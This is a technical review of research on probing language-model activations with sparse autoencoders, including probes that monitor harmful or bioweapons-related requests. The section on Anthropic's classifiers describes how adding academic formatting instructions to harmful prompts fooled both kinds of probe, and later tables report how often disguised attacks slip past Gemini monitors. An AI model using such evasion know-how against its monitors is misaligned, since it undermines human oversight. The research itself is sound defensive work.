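They repeated these tests on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE with about 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. SAE probes again brought no improvement on average under standard conditions, scarcity, imbalance or label noise. Under standard conditions, SAE probes did clearly better on a few tasks, which had not happened with Gemma.

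### Distribution shift and the "living room" latent

A basis of concepts might also help a probe keep working when the text changes, since a concept should stay the same in a new setting. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, with 300 changed examples for each. They translated the text for three tasks, and altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters for three others. For the other two, on grammar and logical entailment, they used existing test sets designed to be unusually hard.

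Here too, the validation data don't represent the test data, so they compared logistic regression on the raw activations with a single SAE probe. The SAE probe often generalised worse, and the probe on raw activations did better overall. But they chose an SAE with an L0 of 114 because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents, even though SAEs with a higher L0 had given better probes. They also ran this test only on Gemma. Both choices make this result weaker evidence than the results for the other conditions.

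The researchers considered two explanations for the SAE probes' failure. The probes might rely on latents that matched the training labels by coincidence, or on relevant latents that stop working after the shift. To test the first explanation, they took the top eight latents for each of three tasks, had one language model describe them, and had another, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance. Removing all but the most relevant latent raised the probe's AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and 0.052 for a question-answering task, but didn't help with the third task, identifying politicians.

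These gains are small compared with the loss that the shift caused. The most relevant latent for "living room" fires on mentions of living rooms and parlours. By itself, it had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translations. The researchers had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The other seven latents had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.65 on the French text, and the best of them supposedly detects laboratory equipment.

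The description of the latent was correct for English but didn't mention that the latent depends on the language. An SAE can split "living room" into separate latents for different languages if that gives sparser codes, since its loss doesn't reward a latent for covering a concept in every form. English-only training data then gives a probe no evidence that the French latent is relevant. A raw-activation probe isn't restricted to the SAE's directions, so it could use a direction that English and French share, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

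Newer SAEs have the same weakness. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) selected latents from the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3 whose labels describe content and which fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. Karne then tested them on the same sentences in Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The latents failed to fire on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also failed on the Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin text, although the two differ only in their letters. Part of the gap between Serbian and English comes from the selection, which required the latents to fire on the English original.

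But Karne also found that many latents are active across languages. Of all the latents active on an English sentence or its reworded Russian version, 39% on average were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. A probe could use these shared latents, but labels on English examples alone don't indicate which latents are shared.

### Recognising questions that have no answer

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested generalisation on a more abstract property, whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and SAEs with 131,000 latents. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer, and then tested them on four other datasets:

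- IDK, which has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value
- questions about the age of a person, who is either a well-known actor or someone with a made-up name

Each of their SAE probes uses one latent. For every latent, they fitted a scale and a constant to predict the label, then kept the latents that did best on SQuAD. The main results use each latent's value before JumpReLU, so each probe is a linear probe limited to 131,000 fixed directions. Using the values after JumpReLU left fewer useful latents but didn't change the overall results.

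On SQuAD itself, the best latents at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe on the raw activations. Neither method was consistently better on the other datasets. Both did well on the equations, and a few of the top latents matched the linear probe on IDK. Some latents did well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly, but the latents did badly on BoolQ. The linear probe's accuracy on new datasets varied a lot between training samples, even though the fitted directions were similar.

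The latents that transferred well are weaker evidence for SAEs than they may seem, because Heindrich and colleagues tested several top latents on each new dataset, and one of several is likely to do well by chance. Someone with only SQuAD data couldn't have known which latent to choose. The quiver test addresses this problem by choosing on validation data. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent elsewhere.

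When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with an accuracy above 80% on every one. Trying many latents doesn't explain this by chance, because even on IDK, the smallest dataset at 484 examples, the best of 131,000 useless latents would reach only about 60%. But the good latents were often different from those found on SQuAD. They conclude that the SAEs contain suitable latents and that the standard search fails to find them.

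Another possibility is that no single latent represents answerability. A latent that responds to famous names would do well on the celebrity questions, and one that responds to undefined variables would do well on the equations, but neither would help with a passage that lacks the answer. The right latent would then depend on the dataset, so a better search on SQuAD data wouldn't solve the problem.

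### Results in favour of SAE probes

Some studies have found an advantage for SAE probes. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on safety-related datasets. They used all the latents instead of a selected few, combined values from many tokens, and set each latent to 1 or 0 depending on whether it passed a threshold. But their baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that thresholding made SAE probes worse. When they combined tokens, SAE probes outperformed the baseline more often, but much of this advantage disappeared once the baseline could use all the tokens too.

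*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that the two studies needn't contradict each other. They use different latents, ways of combining tokens, classifiers and baselines, so the survey warns against attributing the disagreement to any one of these. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports strong potential for SAEs to improve generalisation in image models, so the results for language models may not hold for other kinds of model.

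Researchers have since used the 113 tasks as a benchmark for new methods. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses them to compare SAEs with one another on Gemma-2-2B. In one configuration, probes had an average AUC of 0.79 with one latent and 0.86 with five. These scores help in choosing between SAEs, but not in deciding whether to use one.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that changing coordinates can improve probing without an SAE. It removes what it calls quiet directions from the activations and probes the remaining 768 to 1,792 coordinates. On SAEBench, where probes can use only a few coordinates, this worked better than the raw activations in both layers tested. On the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, it made little difference in one layer and helped slightly in the other. Better sparse probing therefore does not by itself show that a learned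 dictionary has found the right concepts.

### Whether the true features would help

Kantamneni and colleagues, who published their study at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, present it as one carefully tested piece of evidence about SAEs rather than a verdict on the approach. They caution that even a basis of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage, in which case an SAE could describe a model correctly and still fail this test. They suggest repeating the test on simpler models whose true features are known, such as models trained on board games.

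*SynthSAEBench* (2026) takes a similar approach with artificial activations built from known features. It measures how well probes detect each feature with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the positive examples and produces few false positives. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while logistic regression on the raw activations averaged 0.974 over the 4,096 most common features. Because the labels are the true features, a mismatch between the labels and the model's own concepts can't explain the SAE's lower score.

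The same result supports the caution about true features. Since a perfect F1 score is 1, even an SAE that recovered every feature exactly could have improved on logistic regression by only 0.026. But logistic regression was trained on a sample of 2 million activations, so this limit applies only when labels are plentiful. With few labels, the true features could help much more.

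## Detecting harmful requests with sparse autoencoder features

A probe that screens requests to a language model almost always faces distribution shift. Its developers have few real examples of harmful requests, such as those seeking help with a biological weapon, so they often train it on prompts written for the purpose. Real users write in other languages and formats, and some disguise what they want. If latents represent concepts that stay the same across these changes, an SAE probe should be especially useful here.

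### Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained logistic regression probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like findings a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The activations came from the middle layer of each of two models, an 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet. Probes on latents used an L1 penalty, while probes on raw activations used an L2 penalty. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test prompts came from several other synthetic sets and one set labelled "human".

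For each prompt, the probe received either the latents at the last token or the max-pooled latents. Max pooling gave the probe about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. With max pooling, latents matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human set, the last token worked better than max pooling in the smaller model, and raw activations slightly outperformed latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

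The best result for latents came from a synthetic set that Bricken and colleagues had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. The SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 on this set and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts. But latents had no advantage on the human set, which is probably closer to the prompts a monitor would process. Bricken and colleagues suspect that max pooling lets the probe overfit to the synthetic data.

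Adding synthetic biology text to the SAE's training data improved the SAE probe on every set except the human one, possibly because the added text resembled the synthetic prompts. The SAE probe also benefited indirectly from unlabelled text on the right topic, which the raw-activation probe didn't have. If the language model was trained on dialogues with markers for each speaker's turn, the texts for the SAE and the probe needed the same markers.

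Where latents did worse than raw activations, the team could close the gap by adding the predictions of a second probe, trained on the SAE's reconstruction error. To their surprise, the error alone predicted harmfulness about as well as the latents or the raw activations. One possible reason is shrinkage, which leaves part of each active latent's direction in the error. A successful probe on the error therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a concept.

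The SAE probe also had a shortcut that was easy to find. One of the latents that counted most towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits, which appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic data. When the team added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Phrases the team found by inspecting the raw-activation probe's largest weights were much less effective. The raw-activation probe had evidently learned the same shortcut, but inspecting its weights didn't reveal it.

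### How to combine the tokens of a prompt

Kantamneni and colleagues object that the raw-activation baseline in this study was too weak. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations coordinate by coordinate, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes. This pooling method worked poorly in Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests.

They built a stronger baseline, the attention-pooled probe, which learns two vectors, q and v. If xₜ is the activation at token t, the probe computes

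aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

score = Σₜ aₜ(v·xₜ).

The vector v scores each token, as an ordinary linear probe would. The vector q determines each token's weight aₜ, and the weights add up to 1. If q is zero, the result is the unweighted average of the token scores. Because the activations enter only through dot products, an invertible change of basis does not change which scores the probe can produce, as with a linear probe.

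The choice of baseline changed how often SAE probes with 128 latents came out ahead:

| SAE probe uses | Raw-activation baseline uses | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value of each latent over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either of these, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention pooling, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

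More than half of the wins thus disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues write that they used 60 datasets for the pooling tests, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, the number of tasks with separately listed scores. A difference of five tasks supports their criticism of the baseline, but it's too small to estimate precisely how much pooling matters. They had no access to Anthropic's data, so they couldn't check whether the advantage on translated prompts would remain with a better baseline.

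The same problem affects a more favourable study of safety-related tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested probes for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. They used three Gemma 2 models and public SAEs with an L0 near 100. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, then set the latent to 1 or 0.

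The baselines were a raw-activation probe on the last token and TF-IDF, which describes a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. On the toxicity task, the SAE probes had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the raw-activation probes. Neither baseline combined activations from several tokens, so the gain may have come from the additional tokens instead of the latents. The SAE probes also add up latent values across tokens, and longer prompts tend to switch on more latents, so the probes may respond to length.

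The advantage was also less consistent than the best scores suggest. When Gallifant and colleagues averaged over layers, models and language pairs, probes on a small selection of latents, those whose means differed most between classes, had a higher F1 score than probes on the full set, and their scores varied less. Probes trained on English toxicity data had F1 scores 15 to 20% lower on other languages than probes trained on those languages. This drop fits with the "living room" latent not firing in French, although enough of the signal carried over to be useful.

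### DeepMind's test of harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of probing under distribution shift. They probed layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for whether the user intended harm. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts and turned some harmful texts into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text. The shifted test set used other sources, including prompts that sound toxic but aren't, and introduced two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples.

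A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. With at least five latents, SAE probes came close to the linear probe on unshifted data, and with about 20 they could fit the training set. But they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data. The team had expected them to do better there, because a linear probe with thousands of weights has more opportunity to learn misleading cues.

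Because the raw-activation probe was almost perfect, the experiment could not have shown a meaningful advantage for SAE probes, though it could have shown a disadvantage. The team had also used SAE latents to clean the data beforehand. For example, they found that a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at classifying prompts, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without this cleaning, the raw-activation probe might have learned such cues and done worse on the shifted data.

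The original SAEs came from Gemma Scope, whose training data contained no conversations in which the model had written the replies, so the team trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the raw-activation probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference, whereas extra biology text had helped in Anthropic's study. Max pooling helped only a little. The team suggest that Gemma already gathers the relevant information at the token that ends the user's turn, so a probe at that token can use most of it.

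They then trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes can use every direction that the reconstruction preserves, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain their errors. The table shows how far they fell below probes on the raw activations:

| SAE | Training data | New examples, same distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
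| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these gaps are in AUC, like the study's other main results, the reconstruction reduced the score on shifted data from almost 1 to about 0.95 or 0.96. The loss on familiar data was negligible. An SAE that seems to preserve a property in ordinary validation can therefore lose information that a probe needs on shifted data.

### What the team concluded

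After this project, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, at least for the time being, and planned to work on other subjects, such as comparing models with each other and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Their reasons included other groups' negative results from using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer model behaviour, and known defects of SAEs such as feature absorption. They write that the probing results alone wouldn't have been enough to change their direction.

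Smith and colleagues became less sure that even an ideal SAE should produce better probes, but they still recommend SAEs for exploring unexpected behaviour and finding problems in datasets. They don't claim that everyone should stop working on SAEs, or that raw-activation probes will do better under every kind of distribution shift.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, similarly responded that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let a person use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe may use.

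Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that he would have accepted a slightly lower score, but that a large gap implies the SAE failed to find the right concepts. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. Nanda's argument is persuasive if the goal is a useful monitor, since developers need to detect harmful intent. The gap is harder to interpret as evidence about whether an SAE describes the model correctly.

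### Missing latents or a different concept

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence. They suggest several reasons why a probe on a few latents might fail. The human label might combine many of the model's concepts, so that no small set of latents would match it even in a perfect SAE. The SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some directions altogether. Or it might have good latents for the relevant concepts and equally good ones for misleading cues, in which case a probe fitted to the training data could just as easily rely on the misleading ones. They guess that several of these are true at once.

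Additional experiments could separate these explanations. Suppose we train two probes with labels from both the original and the shifted data, so that neither can rely on a cue that works in only one of them. One probe uses the whole reconstruction and the other uses the best small set of latents. If only one explanation applied, we would expect these results compared with a raw-activation probe:

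| Explanation | Probe on the whole reconstruction | Probe on a few latents |
|---|---|---|
| The label combines many of the model's concepts | about as good | worse |
| The latents represent the relevant concepts badly | about as good | worse |
| The dictionary lacks a necessary direction | worse | worse |
| The original training data led the probe to misleading latents | about as good | about as good |

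DeepMind's reconstruction result suggests that missing directions are part of the problem. But the team trained the probe on reconstructions only from the original distribution, so it may have relied on cues that failed after the shift. Retraining it with some shifted examples would show whether the reconstructions had lost the information.

The results from these two probes can't show whether the latents were learned badly or the label doesn't match the model's concepts. Testing that requires a target defined by the model itself. Another commenter in the discussion with Marks imagined a model with a concept that has a correlation of 0.98 with human labels of harmful intent. An SAE that found this concept exactly would describe the model correctly, but a probe on it would still get some of the human labels wrong. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, for example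 whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

If a few latents matched the raw activations at predicting refusals but were worse at predicting the human label, the label would be the likely problem. If they were worse at both, the result would be less informative, because refusal may also depend on many concepts. Intervening on the latents and checking whether refusals change would give further evidence of whether the model uses them.

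### Monitors in deployed systems

Google uses probes with its Gemini models, and the published work behind them is on raw activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses activations the model already computes. The main difficulty was handling prompts of up to a million tokens, because training on them took a lot of compute and probes trained on short prompts didn't generalise to them.

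Attention pooling can fail on long prompts. Suppose, for example, that one token of a prompt is harmful, with v·x = 5 and q·x = 6, and every other token has v·x = −1 and q·x = 0.

| Prompt length | Average score | Attention-pooled score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.94 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.98 | 5 |

The harmful token has 403 times the weight of any other token, but 99,999 harmless tokens together still outweigh it. Taking the highest score avoids this, but it also gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore apply attention within windows of ten tokens and use the highest window score. Their attention probes also pass each activation through a small MLP first. These are some of their results:

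| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention within windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention-pooled probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

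Changing the pooling reduced the share of missed long attacks from 88% to 3% without any long training prompts. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. The pooling change helped little with the disguised attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. When the 8% of prompts with the least certain scores from the windowed probe were passed to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. The study didn't include SAE probes, so it can't show whether latents would have helped with the disguised attacks.

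SAE probes have also been used in a commercial product, for a different task. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, trained the probes on synthetic messages because it couldn't use customers' personal data. The probes use activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model, to classify every token.

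On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than the raw-activation probes, including one with attention pooling. It also matched a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task when the exact boundaries of each item had to match, but did worse when partial matches counted. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe. The result is a counterexample to the claim that SAE probes always generalise worse, but it comes from the company that built the system, and outsiders can't check it on Rakuten's data. A 2026 episode of the podcast Latent Space, which also covers the Rakuten project, lists personal data among the detection tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

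The type of classifier may explain part of the gap. Goodfire used a random forest for the latents and XGBoost for its main raw-activation probe. Both combine many decision trees, which normally test one coordinate at a time, so they depend on the axes and are at a disadvantage in the residual stream. In Anthropic's study, decision trees worked better on latents than on raw activations, although both did worse than logistic regression. The attention-pooled probe doesn't depend on the axes in this way, and it came closer to the SAE probe on Rakuten's data.

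Goodfire suggests other reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies. Its shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger, its task concerns single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of its text is Japanese. On English data alone, with no shift between training and test data, the SAE probe had no advantage. Goodfire's SAE was also narrower than most, with 8 latents per dimension instead of the more common 32. The company expects wider SAEs to split features more finely, which could make a probe trained on few examples generalise worse.

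## How the result depends on which autoencoder was trained

Goodfire's explanation holds only if a probe's performance depends on the width of its SAE. Two SAEs for the same activations can also differ in their random seed, sparsity, architecture and training data. These differences could change a probe's accuracy, or only which latents it selects.

### Matching latents across random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights and can settle in many different solutions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the results differ. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner in the other SAE and makes the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible.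 Suppose that two SAEs have two latents each, with these similarities:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.6. Pairing A₁ with its closest match, B₁, would leave A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.0.

Paulo and Belrose ran the matching twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so 0.7 is far above chance. But it corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so even shared latents can point in noticeably different directions.

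Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%, although both runs saw the same data in the same order. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it accurately predicted when it would fire. The latent paired with it in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. A probe trained on that other SAE would have had no close equivalent of the citation latent.

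Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Kantamneni and colleagues' results on Gemma therefore don't show how much their probes would vary with the SAE's seed.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the SAEs in this study were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

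The unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

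Losing such latents should matter little for many labels. But it could have a large effect on a particular label even if its effect on the average prediction is small. For example, a probe for a specific spelling or phrase might rely on these surface patterns.

The unstable latents also had more in common than the matching suggests. Together, their directions occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and a subspace fitted to the unstable directions of one SAE captured those of the others almost as well as its own. In an artificial example, the researchers placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The SAEs learned nearly the same directions for the 80 features every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a crowded plane can be divided up in many ways. Gerasimov and colleagues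 don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

Using a different SAE could change a probe's explanation without changing its accuracy. If two SAEs divide the same plane differently, a property may need one latent from the first and two from the second, as in the earlier example of rotated axes. Ignoring the encoders' thresholds, a probe with two latents can produce the same scores with either SAE, but a probe with one latent can't.

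### Should consistency be a goal?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report how consistent their SAEs are across runs. Without consistency, each new SAE needs to be interpreted from scratch, and other researchers can't easily replicate a finding about a particular latent. They propose measuring consistency by matching the decoder directions of two SAEs and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the matched pairs. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80, which they take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. The score is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the latents matched.

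Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs more stable than five other designs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also classed only 0.3% of latents as unstable in a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 64, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). Part of the disagreement may come from rare latents, since Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many latents that hardly ever fired, and these lowered the average stability.

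An SAE can closely match the true features and still have low consistency between runs. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features, the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those of another run. With more latents than features, two SAEs can represent the same feature with different sets of near-duplicate latents.

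### Wider SAEs and missing cases

Feature splitting and absorption both depend on the autoencoder's width. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named absorption and measured it using the first letters of words. For example, a latent for the word "lion" can absorb the direction of a general latent for words that start with L, so the general latent doesn't activate on "lion".

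Absorption limits how many words a one-latent probe can find. Suppose the test set has 100 different words that start with L, and 20 of them have latents that absorb the L direction. The general L latent is zero on those 20 words, as it is on words that start with other letters, so no cut-off can separate the two groups. The probe can find at most 80 of the 100 words without also accepting words that start with other letters.

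Adding more latents to the probe helps only slowly, because the "lion" latent fires on just one of the 100 positive examples. Its average over the positive class is therefore small, and a ranking by class means will put it far down the list. If "lion" doesn't occur in the training data, the probe can't learn to use that latent. A probe on raw activations doesn't have this problem, because the raw activation contains the L direction for all 100 words.

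Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, report both absorption and one-latent probe accuracy for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. These are their results at the lowest L0 they tested for each design, between 80 and 107, with the full training data:

| SAE | Absorption, 16,384 latents | Absorption, 65,536 latents | Probe accuracy, 16,384 latents | Probe accuracy, 65,536 latents |
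|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.27 | 0.52 | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| BatchTopK | 0.09 | 0.25 | 76.5% | 73.1% |
| JumpReLU | 0.14 | 0.27 | 74.8% | 71.8% |
| Matryoshka | 0.01 | 0.02 | 80.6% | 78.2% |

In all four designs, the wider SAE had more absorption and its one-latent probes were two to three points less accurate. But absorption can't be the main reason for the differences between designs, because the narrower ReLU SAE had far more absorption than the Matryoshka SAE but the same probe accuracy. The effect of width is uncertain, because each row compares only one SAE of each width, and at an L0 of about 160 the wider BatchTopK SAE had the better probes.

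### Why larger SAEs don't settle on final units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that, as SAEs grow, they do not converge on a complete list of a model's basic features, called canonical units. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others could only replace latents that the smaller SAE already had.

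Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger SAE can therefore add latents that combine simpler ones, rather than latents that are more basic. They suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. A probe that detects scientists might need only one latent from a smaller SAE, but a separate latent for each famous scientist from a larger one.

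### Sparsity and architecture

The choice of SAE seems to matter less when the probe can use more latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their probes' performance depended little on SAE width. They also compared eight SAE architectures and found no significant trend in probe performance, even though newer architectures reconstruct activations better. Probes did perform better with a higher L0 and with more latents selected.

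However, a higher L0 makes the latents themselves less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the L0 of their TopK SAEs from 32 to 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50%, and the share of unstable ones rose from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between seeds at a higher L0.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a similar drawback within a single SAE. They measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. Rare latents, active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, also fired on the paraphrase 64.5% of the time with an L0 limit of 32 and 49.7% of the time with a limit of 128. Quadrupling the width changed the average rate by less than two percentage points.

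The reason is the cut-off in TopK. With a higher limit, more latents have values close to the cut-off, and a small change in wording can change their order. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the rate for rare latents by 8.8 points on new texts and had little effect on the reconstruction. They didn't test probes, but a probe that relies on one rare latent would be more affected by rewording than one that uses many latents or the values before the cut-off.

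### The amount of training data

Training an SAE usually takes hundreds of millions of activations or more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues reduced this number from 500 million to 50, 25 and 5 million, then matched the latents of the resulting SAEs to those of the full-data versions. They used the same criterion for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose:

| Training activations | BatchTopK latents shared with the full-data SAE | ReLU latents shared with the full-data SAE |
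|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million, the encoder and decoder matchings still agreed on a partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, so the small SAE was still related to the large one. But most pairs pointed in clearly different directions. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues describe, both latents have the same index. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. With different seeds, the overlap could be even lower.

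The probes changed much less. Across the 24 SAE settings on Gemma-2-2B, one-latent probes on the 5-million SAEs were on average only about 0.5 points less accurate than those on the full-data SAEs, with differences ranging from 5.1 points less accurate to 6.2 points more accurate. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with more data. For one BatchTopK setting, it was 73.2%, 78.7%, 72.9% and 76.5% as the data increased. These swings may occur because a one-latent probe depends on whether the SAE happens to have a suitable latent for the task.

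### Very large activations

Many language models produce a few extremely large values in their activations, often at the first token of a text. Attention heads use these values to direct attention to a token where it has little effect. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

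A TopK SAE can represent the same direction in many ways. For example, a latent along (1, 0) with the value 1 reconstructs (1, 0) exactly. So do the latents (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with the value 0.625 each, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise the size of the values, so the loss is the same for both solutions if k is large enough for both latents to be active. An L1 penalty is lower for the first solution, because its only value is 1, while the values in the second add up to 1.25.

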